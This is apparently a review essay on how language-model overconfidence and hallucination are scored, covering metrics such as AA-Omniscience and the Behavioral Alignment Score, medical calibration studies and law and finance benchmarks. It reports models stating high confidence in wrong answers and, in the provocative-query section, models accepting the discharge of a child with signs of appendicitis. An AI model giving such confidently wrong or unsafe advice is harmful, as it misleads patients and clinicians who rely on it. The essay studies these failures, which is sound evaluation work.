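Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties depend only on the answer a model picks, not on where the rest of its probability goes. He compares two models on a multiple-choice question that includes the option "I don't know". Both give 40% to the right answer, C. The first gives 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", while the second gives 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know". Both choose C, so both get full marks under accuracy scoring or with any penalty.

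His distributional correctness score separates them. In its default form it is

score = (probability on the right answer − probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know")

The first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Scores range from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 0.

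The score has a serious flaw as a measure of overconfidence, because it rewards a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model thinks option A is 60% likely to be right and option B 40%. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when A is right and −0.2 when B is, which averages 0.04. If it claims 100% for A, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Its best strategy is to claim certainty when its top answer is more than 50% likely to be right and to abstain otherwise. A 1-point penalty rewards the same strategy. Burns deliberately chose not to use a proper scoring rule, arguing that the aim is trustworthy behaviour, not calibrated probabilities.

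He applied the score to six small models, of up to about 8 billion parameters, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%. The negative scores partly reflect the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores −0.5 with four options but 0 with two, and results on the two-option benchmarks COPA, PIQA and Winogrande were all between about 0 and 0.1. The score requires a probability for every option, so it can't be used for free-text questions or with many closed models.

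### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers in a widely followed leaderboard. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, which could favour OpenAI's models. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it is only partly an open rubric.

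An LLM judge gives each answer one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct. A reply that says the model doesn't know but names two candidates counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right. The judge's instructions are not entirely consistent. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference of "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a reference of "28".

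Two results matter besides accuracy:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The index applies a 1-point penalty, so its implied threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The table shows three models from the first release in November 2025. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded figures in the columns before them.

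| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than either, yet its index was higher than GPT-5's because it abstained so often. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

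A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. No model came close to refusing everything, and even the most cautious one answered 42% of the questions. Refusing every question does better still on the hallucination rate, where it gives a perfect 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small probably achieved this by declining to answer nearly everything it didn't know, which is honest but limits how useful the model is.

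Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, the best on both. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, meaning that when the model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, and the very small LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%.

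No single model led in every domain in the original results. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis presents the domain scores in a chart, coloured from lowest to highest within each domain. A green cell therefore means that a model scored high relative to the other models in that domain, but it may still have given more wrong answers than right ones.

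According to Artificial Analysis, its overall Intelligence Index weights the two components separately, with 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. This weighting can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. For example, a model that gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and abstains on 9 earns 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points from these components. If it turns one abstention into a right answer, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, and its points fall to 10.00. The plain index would rise from 67 to 68.

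### Averaging over every threshold

Any single penalty favours models whose level of caution happens to suit it. The Behavioral Alignment Score, which Wu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, instead averages over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The model always gives an answer and a stated confidence *s*. For each threshold *t*, the score is based on what would happen if a user accepted the answer when *s* was at least *t* and discarded it otherwise.

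A user whose threshold is above *s* discards the answer, which contributes 0. For every threshold from 0 to *s*, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses *t* / (1 − *t*), the penalty derived above. Adding these up over all thresholds gives

right answer: *s*

wrong answer: −∫₀ˢ *t* / (1 − *t*) d*t* = *s* + ln(1 − *s*)

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
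| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for stating confidence *s* is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope in *s* is 1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*), which is positive when *s* is below *p* and negative when *s* is above it. The expected score is therefore highest when the model states *p* exactly, as under any proper scoring rule.

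Log loss has the same property, but it penalizes misplaced doubt as heavily as misplaced certainty. Suppose a model gives one right answer and one wrong one. Its average log loss is 3.45 whether it has 99.9% confidence in both answers or 0.1% confidence in both. The Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45 in the first case and just above zero in the second, so a model that doubts everything is rated as useless but not harmful.

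The score also gives every threshold equal weight, so a user who would accept an answer with a 5% chance of being right counts as much as one who needs a 95% chance. For safety-critical uses, Wu and colleagues offer versions that give high thresholds more weight. On the medical questions described below, the strictest version lowers GPT-4o's score from 0.70 to 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.76 to 0.60, roughly doubling the gap between them.

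The score also measures a hypothetical decision, in which someone uses the model's confidence to filter its answers. It doesn't measure whether the model itself would have declined to answer.

### Medical exam questions against short facts

Wu and colleagues compared twelve models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and on SimpleQA. All twelve had positive scores on MedQA, where their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2.6 and 14.2 points, and negative scores on SimpleQA, where it was between 49.0 and 84.2 points. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the MedQA score that each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

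| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA score | MedQA accuracy | MedQA score | MedQA score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | −0.48 | 92% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Grok-3 | 33% | −0.90 | 91% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | −1.30 | 91% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | −2.97 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | −3.86 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 8% | −3.63 | 81% | 0.39 | 0.49 |

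These results don't show that the models' confidence reliably reflects their medical knowledge. GPT-4o's ECE was 3.5 points on MedQA and 70.5 on SimpleQA. Its average confidence on MedQA must have been between 88% and 95%, and on SimpleQA it was about 92% if the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been about equally confident on both tests, which was close to its accuracy only on MedQA, where it was usually right. The last column also supports this reading, since GPT-4o's individual confidences on MedQA scored no better than giving the same confidence for every question, and Phi-4's scored worse.

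The tests also differ in format and difficulty. MedQA questions have four answer options, while SimpleQA questions require free-text answers and were chosen to be hard. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA answers and its grades matched human grades on all 200 answers in a random sample.

More accurate models generally scored better, but not always. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and Mistral's small model got 5.0%. GPT-4o still scored worse, at −5.06 compared with −1.68, because its confidence in its wrong answers was much higher.

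### Answers stated at 100%

As with log loss, a wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%. This limits the penalty to 8.21 points. It would be 3.62 points with a cap of 99% and 10.51 with a cap of 99.999%. Each extra nine in the cap adds about 2.3 points to the maximum penalty but hardly changes the score for a right answer.

The choice can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, with 90% confidence in every right answer. Model A's confidence is 100% on 5 of its wrong answers and 50% on the other 25. Model B's confidence is 90% on all 30 of its wrong answers.

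| Cap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 99.99% | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Both rankings are valid. Model A is better if the user can tolerate a few severe errors in exchange for useful expressions of doubt on other questions. Otherwise, Model B is better.

Models state 100% confidence often enough for the choice of cap to matter. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence on about 14% of all questions. With a maximum possible score of 1, those errors alone would lower its average score by about 1.2 points if confidence were capped at 99.99%, but by only about 0.5 if it were capped at 99%.

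The cap probably also affects one of the clearest contrasts in the comparison of twelve models. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium model had almost the same accuracy and ECE (68 and 69 points), but scored −2.97 and −1.26. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama giving more wrong answers with near 100% confidence, and these are the answers whose penalty depends on the cap. An evaluator who uses the score should state the cap, repeat the calculation with a lower one, and report how many wrong answers the model gave with 100% confidence.

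## What the measurements show in medicine

Most studies of model confidence in medicine use multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to grade. According to *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, only a minority of evaluations report calibration.

### Two exam studies of models from 2024

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier. The 655 questions came from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965 questions. Each model chose an answer and divided 100% confidence among the four options.

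On average, the models were 76.1% confident when they were right and 74.4% confident when they were wrong. Llama 3 70B had the largest difference, 5.9 points, followed by GPT-4o with 5.4. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) tested 48 models on 300 questions from an American self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists between March and December 2024. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. Software and GPT-4o extracted both, and people checked the results. Every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy. The best Brier scores were 0.157 for o1-preview and 0.21 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and all three had an AUROC of about 0.6. In the six models that the researchers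 also analyzed by question difficulty, confidence barely changed as the questions got harder and accuracy fell.

All three models would have had better Brier scores if they had given the same confidence for every question, equal to their overall accuracy. o1-preview got 81.6% of the questions right, and a constant confidence of 81.6% would have scored 0.150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both got 74% right, and a constant 74% would have scored 0.19.

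Several models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Model | Licensing exams: accuracy | Licensing exams: confidence | Gastroenterology: accuracy | Gastroenterology: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84% | 67% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 55% | 84% |

GPT-4o had the same accuracy in both studies, but it was underconfident by 11 points in one and overconfident by 15 in the other. The way confidence was elicited probably explains much of this difference, since the models had to divide 100% among the options only in the licensing study. Naderi and colleagues also told the models to answer as experts, which they acknowledge may have raised confidence. The questions differ too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

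The studies' results are much closer on discrimination. If GPT-4o's confidences on the licensing questions were normally distributed with the spreads that Omar and colleagues report, its 5.4-point difference would give an AUROC of about 0.60, close to its AUROC of 0.604 on the gastroenterology questions.

The gastroenterology study has two flaws that affect its numbers. Of the 300 questions, 138 included images, but the models received only the text, so they sometimes lacked evidence that a doctor taking the exam would see. A limit on reply length also cut off some answers before the model stated its confidence, especially with reasoning models. The researchers recovered 12,307 of 14,400 possible confidences.

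### MedMCQA in 2026

Newer models are better calibrated on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and asked the models for their confidence in a second call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 6.0 points, followed by GPT-5 with 6.3. The older GPT-4o had the highest, 12.7. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90%, but fifth in calibration.

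The average error was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of 2 to 4 points on 100 such questions by chance, so the figure for skin may be mostly noise, but the figure for social and preventive medicine is too large for that. The study doesn't report AUROC, so a doctor can't tell from it whether low confidence would have helped identify wrong answers.

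In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues used 500 MedMCQA questions to study missing and ambiguous information. They tested GPT-5, from 2025, and four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model chose a lettered answer and gave its confidence in it.

In one experiment, the researchers added warnings to the questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct. The table shows confident errors, which are wrong answers with confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions.

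| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Confidence, strongest warning | Confidence, right option removed | Abstained, right option removed | Confident errors, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 80% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 86% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 24% | 76% |

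The table omits Llama 3 8B because its results are inconsistent. The paper reports a higher rate of confident errors (82.8%) than of errors overall (79.8%) for this model.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to respond to uncertainty. The warnings are poor evidence for this because they didn't remove any clinical facts. Accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have too. The warnings also had a larger effect than the averages show. GPT-4o-mini's confident errors fell from 25% of answers to 16%, probably because many of its confidence scores were close to the 80% cutoff.

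Removing the right option is a harder test, but which model does better depends on the measure. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it made fewer than half as many confident errors because its confidence fell by 12 points. The wording of the new option, "insufficient information", is also questionable because the question still contains all its original information. A model that has worked out the missing answer could reasonably think the new option is false, but it should still have low confidence in any of the wrong options.

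The wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On 250 licensing-style questions with the right option removed, the models still chose an answer 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. It also made Grok 3 less accurate on ordinary questions, but the other models' accuracy fell by only about a percentage point.

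### Dementia or depression

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. The model had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from Alzheimer-type disease or depression. Nazzal built 45 invented cases from a list of clinical features. The cases varied in how far the evidence favoured one diagnosis (strongly, moderately or not at all) and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The model saw each case under three prompts. It gave a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100, and judged whether it needed more information.

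The evenly balanced cases had no right answer. Of the 108 replies to the other cases, 93.5% were correct, with an average confidence of 78.4%, so the model was underconfident by 15 points. Its AUROC was 0.876. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when information was missing. All 27 replies to evenly balanced cases included a statement that more information was needed.

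*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for the same model on MetaMedQA. *Medmarks* (2026) describes MetaMedQA as a set of 1,373 exam-style questions, some of them unanswerable or fictional, with "None of the above" and "I don't know" among the options. The table also shows GPT-5.5, a newer and much stronger model.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | AUROC |
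|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, dementia or depression | 93.5% | 78.4% | −15 points | 0.876 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, MetaMedQA | 56.4% | 79.7% | +23 points | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.5, dementia or depression | 100% | 78.6% | −21 points | No errors to compare |
| GPT-5.5, MetaMedQA | 84.9% | 91.2% | +6 points | 0.819 |

GPT-4.1 nano's confidence was almost the same on both tests, so it went from underconfident to overconfident because its accuracy fell, which is another example of the hard-easy effect.

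The difference in AUROC probably comes from how clearly the difficulty shows in the questions. Nazzal deliberately varied the strength of the evidence, and the model could see from the text whether a case had many clear signs or only a few mixed ones. Exam questions normally contain enough evidence for one answer. A model that gets one wrong often lacks a piece of medical knowledge, and it can't detect that gap from the question. After Nazzal adjusted for the strength and quality of the evidence and the prompt, confidence was only about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is close to GPT-4o's difference on the licensing exams.

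The high AUROC is also based on very little data. GPT-4.1 nano made seven errors, all on cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease. Because each case appeared three times, these errors came from at most five cases. Five of the seven errors were among the nine replies to cases in which signs of depression conflicted with the evidence for Alzheimer's. Accuracy on those nine replies was 44% and confidence was 73%, so the model was overconfident by 28 points on this kind of patient, although it was mostly cautious elsewhere.

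Results for GPT-5 also vary with the test. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 in Nazzal's experiment, but *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

The best evidence of progress on exam questions is GPT-5.5's result on MetaMedQA. Its Brier score was 0.112, better than the 0.128 it would have got if its confidence on every question had equalled its overall accuracy. It correctly identified 68% of the questions whose right answer was missing from the options and 56% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 19% and 26% for GPT-4.1 nano. But its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high.

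### Taking clinical facts away

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li, Shung and Stadie tested whether models' confidence responds to missing information by giving them the same cases with and without some of the facts. They divided cases into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests, then showed the models the history with different combinations of the rest. The models chose among four abdominal diseases in real emergency-department cases, and named the diagnosis in free text in cases adapted from MedQA.

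The model answered each version of a case several times, and its success rate was the share of correct answers. Separately, before answering, it stated the probability that it could answer correctly with the information available.

Suppose a model diagnoses a case correctly 20% of the time from the history alone and 80% of the time when it also has the scan. If it states 50% confidence both times, it will look perfectly calibrated over many such cases, but the doctor will have no sign that the scan was worth ordering. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how well changes in a model's confidence followed changes in its success rate. In the table, 1 would be a perfect correlation.

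| Model and cases | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, after training | Correlation of changes, stated confidence | Correlation of changes, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, emergency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2.6, MedQA | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, emergency | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MedQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Stated confidence was moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it only weakly tracked changes in the available evidence. Some of the weakness may come from noise, because a success rate estimated from a handful of answers is imprecise.

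For training, Li and colleagues defined confidence differently, as the model's probability of choosing to answer now rather than seek more information. They trained this probability to match the success rates. The improvement suggests that the text of a case contains usable signs of missing evidence that stated confidence doesn't fully reflect. However, a hospital would need cases with known diagnoses to train on, and the result applies only to the model that produced the success rates.

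### Open-ended medical advice

Patients don't normally ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and they often leave out facts that a doctor would ask for. Handler and colleagues used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. LLM judges decided whether each reply gave specific guidance when it should have asked a question, expressed uncertainty, refused or sent the patient to urgent care. The researchers also used 191 queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model gave specific guidance when it shouldn't have.

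| Model | Exam questions without the right option | HealthBench questions | Queries written to provoke errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the provocative queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions but second worst on HealthBench. Exam scores for abstaining when appropriate are therefore a poor guide to which model will be most careful with patients.

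The models answered prematurely most often when a question lacked important context but contained no obvious danger signs. In these cases, the rate ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. When a question lacked context but contained signs of an emergency, the rate was between 5% and 36%. The models seem to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

Handler and colleagues measured whether a model committed to an answer, not the probability it assigned to being correct. These rates are therefore not overconfidence gaps, and they can't be used to calculate a calibration error. The grading also relied on LLM judges instead of clinicians alone.

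Other research suggests the same weakness at the start of a case. Researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents on tests of how new information should change a clinical hypothesis, and that the researchers blamed overconfidence.

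Direct measurements of confidence in open-ended medical answers are scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* summarises an earlier study of open-ended clinical scenarios. In that study, agreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, and stated confidence was consistently too high.

### Grading a drug name and a management plan

This shortage exists partly because open-ended medical answers are hard to label right or wrong. Drug names are an easier case. If the question is which drug's overdose doctors treat with acetylcysteine, the reference answer is "paracetamol", and adding "acetaminophen" and some brand names as aliases covers nearly every correct reply.

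A management plan is much harder. In one of Handler and colleagues' provocative queries, a five-year-old has had three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, with fever, nausea and several physical signs of appendicitis. The user asks for discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a follow-up appointment in the morning. The safe response is to question the discharge and call for surgical consultation and admission. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the discharge, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, and a grader that looked only for "appendicitis" would mark those replies correct.

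Suppose the reference answer is instead "surgical consultation and admission", and a model gives three replies on different occasions. The replies and confidences below are invented.

| Reply | Confidence | Safe? | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't send her home. Call the surgeons now and keep her in hospital." | 90% | Yes | Wrong |
| "She needs an urgent surgical review and a bed on the ward tonight." | 80% | Yes | Wrong |
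| "Discharge her with antibiotics. Surgical consultation and admission can wait until morning." | 60% | No | Right |

The matcher gets all three labels wrong. The model was least confident in its one dangerous reply, so its true AUROC is 1, but the measured AUROC is 0. Adding aliases wouldn't solve the problem, because a safe plan can be written in too many ways to list, and a dangerous plan can contain any of the same phrases.

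A list of criteria works better. A physician can give points for requesting a surgeon and keeping the child in hospital, and subtract points for sending her home. But the result is a partial score, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff for a correct answer or ask the model for its confidence in something more specific, such as whether a surgeon would consider the plan safe. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of confidence in answers about medical images, calls calibration "a fundamentally harder problem" when answers can be partly correct.

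### Medical images and unequal harm

Some 2026 studies of confidence in diagnoses from images also give mixed results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on diagnosing blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's calibration error was 25 points and Gemini's was 8. Claude could hardly have had such a good Brier score with such a large calibration error unless it was usually right but underconfident.

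In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the models answered each case 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the calibration error was 22 points for average stated confidence and 12 points for a measure based on agreement among the answers. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the errors were 28 and 27 points, respectively.

*From ABCD to AI* tested three models on skin lesions that might be melanoma. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were about 8 points less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, and Gemini 3 was about 2 points less confident. This is a difference in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, although the paper describes GPT-5 and Grok 4 as better calibrated. All three models were overconfident by 13 to 15 points, with accuracies of 65% to 71%.

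When Gemini 3 missed a malignant lesion, its average confidence was 84.6%. The usual scores would count such a miss the same as an equally confident false alarm, although a missed melanoma can kill the patient and a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy.

Suppose a doctor considers a missed melanoma 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then justified when the chance of cancer is above 5%, so a verdict of "benign" should reassure this doctor only if the model is well calibrated and more than 95% confident. If it is well calibrated but only 85% confident, the chance of cancer is still 15%, three times the threshold for a biopsy. An evaluator who uses one cutoff of 80% for every confident error would treat 85% and 95% confidence alike. It would be more useful to report missed cancers and false alarms separately, each with a cutoff that reflects the harm.

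## What the measurements show in law, finance and safety

Most studies of model confidence cover one field, and their methods differ so much that a medical result is hard to compare with a legal one. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that applies the same procedure to medicine, law and finance. It contains 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. All six are well behind the best current models.

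### One benchmark for several fields

Most of the confidence scores in this benchmark come from separate programs. The researchers trained these to predict whether a model's answer was right from its internal activations, its token probabilities or the text of its reasoning. For training, they used 1,000 questions from each of ten other question sets.

One method uses the model's stated confidence. After the model answers, it receives its own reasoning and picks one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%).

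Averaged over all models and question sets, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 28 points and an AUROC of 0.60. Among the trained programs, the best average ECE was 15 points and the best average AUROC was 0.67, achieved by different programs. Results varied widely between models. For EXAONE-Deep-32B, stated confidence had an ECE of 18 points and an AUROC of 0.68, not far behind the 14 points and 0.70 of the trained program that was best calibrated overall.

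The researchers graded multiple-choice answers with a matching rule and used GPT-5-nano to compare free-text answers with the reference answer. To justify using a language model as a grader, they cite earlier work in which GPT-4's grades differed from people's by 4.5% on average. They acknowledge that no experts labelled the answers in their own benchmark.

The table shows Brier scores for five of the six test sets, where lower is better. The "trained reader" is the best-calibrated program, a small language model that reads the question and the whole chain of reasoning. The last column is the score each model would get by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The accuracies and the last column are averages over the six models, calculated from the published counts.

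| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Trained reader | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 26% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| FinQA (finance) | 29% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (law) | 62% | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Big-Bench Hard (general reasoning) | 72% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Medicine, finance and law have the three worst scores for stated confidence, but they also have the three lowest accuracies, and the scores improve almost exactly in step with accuracy. The scores therefore may not support the common worry that models are least reliable about their own knowledge where mistakes do the most harm. Some of the accuracies are also hard to believe.

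### Two results that look like errors in the test

The medical labels in this benchmark are probably wrong. All six models got between 23% and 29% of the MedMCQA questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet Qwen3-14B got 83% right on the medical exam questions that the researchers used for training.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they used the full MedMCQA test set of 6,150 questions. According to *MedLLM* (2026), the answer keys for that set are not public, so its evaluation used the 4,183 validation questions. *The Order Effect* (2025) also used the validation set for this reason, and excluded questions whose answer field was −1, which marks a missing answer. If the benchmark's software turned this placeholder into a letter, every model would score about 25%, however much medicine it knew.

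The confidence results fit this explanation. Labels unrelated to the answers give an AUROC of about 0.5, and the trained programs' AUROCs on MedMCQA were nearly all between 0.50 and 0.53. The trained reader's calibration error was 49 points on MedMCQA, compared with 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of general exam questions. The researchers conclude that MedMCQA is exceptionally challenging for confidence methods, but missing answers seem a more likely cause of these results. I would not use the medical row as evidence about medicine.

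In the mathematics row, five models got 84% to 94% of the MATH questions right, while Magistral-Small got 4%. Magistral got 72% on the medical training questions, so it wasn't generally broken. The researchers ran it with a high frequency penalty to stop repetitive text, which makes a token less likely each time the model uses it. Arithmetic has to reuse the same digits, so the penalty may have garbled the calculations.

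Magistral's failure on MATH raises the six-model average Brier score for stated confidence to 0.21. Judging by the spread of the scores, the average for the other five models is probably below 0.1. Magistral also got only 3% right on FinQA, which requires calculation too, and this makes the finance row worse.

### Legal questions

The best-known early measurements in law concern invented cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models of that time specific, checkable questions about US federal court cases. The models hallucinated at least 58% of the time and had trouble predicting when they would do so. Those models are long out of date, so the results don't describe what a lawyer would encounter today.

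The LegalBench results are more recent, but the tasks are very different from asking a model to find a precedent. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sampled 15 of LegalBench's 162 tasks, for a total of 21,167 questions. One task, yes-or-no questions about citizenship law around the world, makes up 44% of the questions, and another 21% ask whether a post discusses a housing problem. Most of the rest ask the model to classify a sentence or a contract clause, for example by saying whether it grants a licence.

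On these questions, stated confidence and the trained reader both had an AUROC of 0.60, so neither helped much in finding the wrong answers. The trained reader did far better on MMLU-Pro, with 0.78. Its training may partly explain the gap, because the only legal questions it trained on came from law exams, nearly half of them about Swiss law, and answering those has little in common with sorting contract clauses.

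A legal benchmark also has trouble defining a right answer, for three reasons.

The same legal question can have opposite answers in two countries or two American states. Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) note in *AdversaRiskQA*, a test of false claims about health, finance and law, that jurisdiction and the parties involved strongly affect whether a legal statement is true. For their basic legal questions, they looked for general principles and avoided situations specific to one jurisdiction. This makes the reference answers safer but leaves out the local rules that people most often need.

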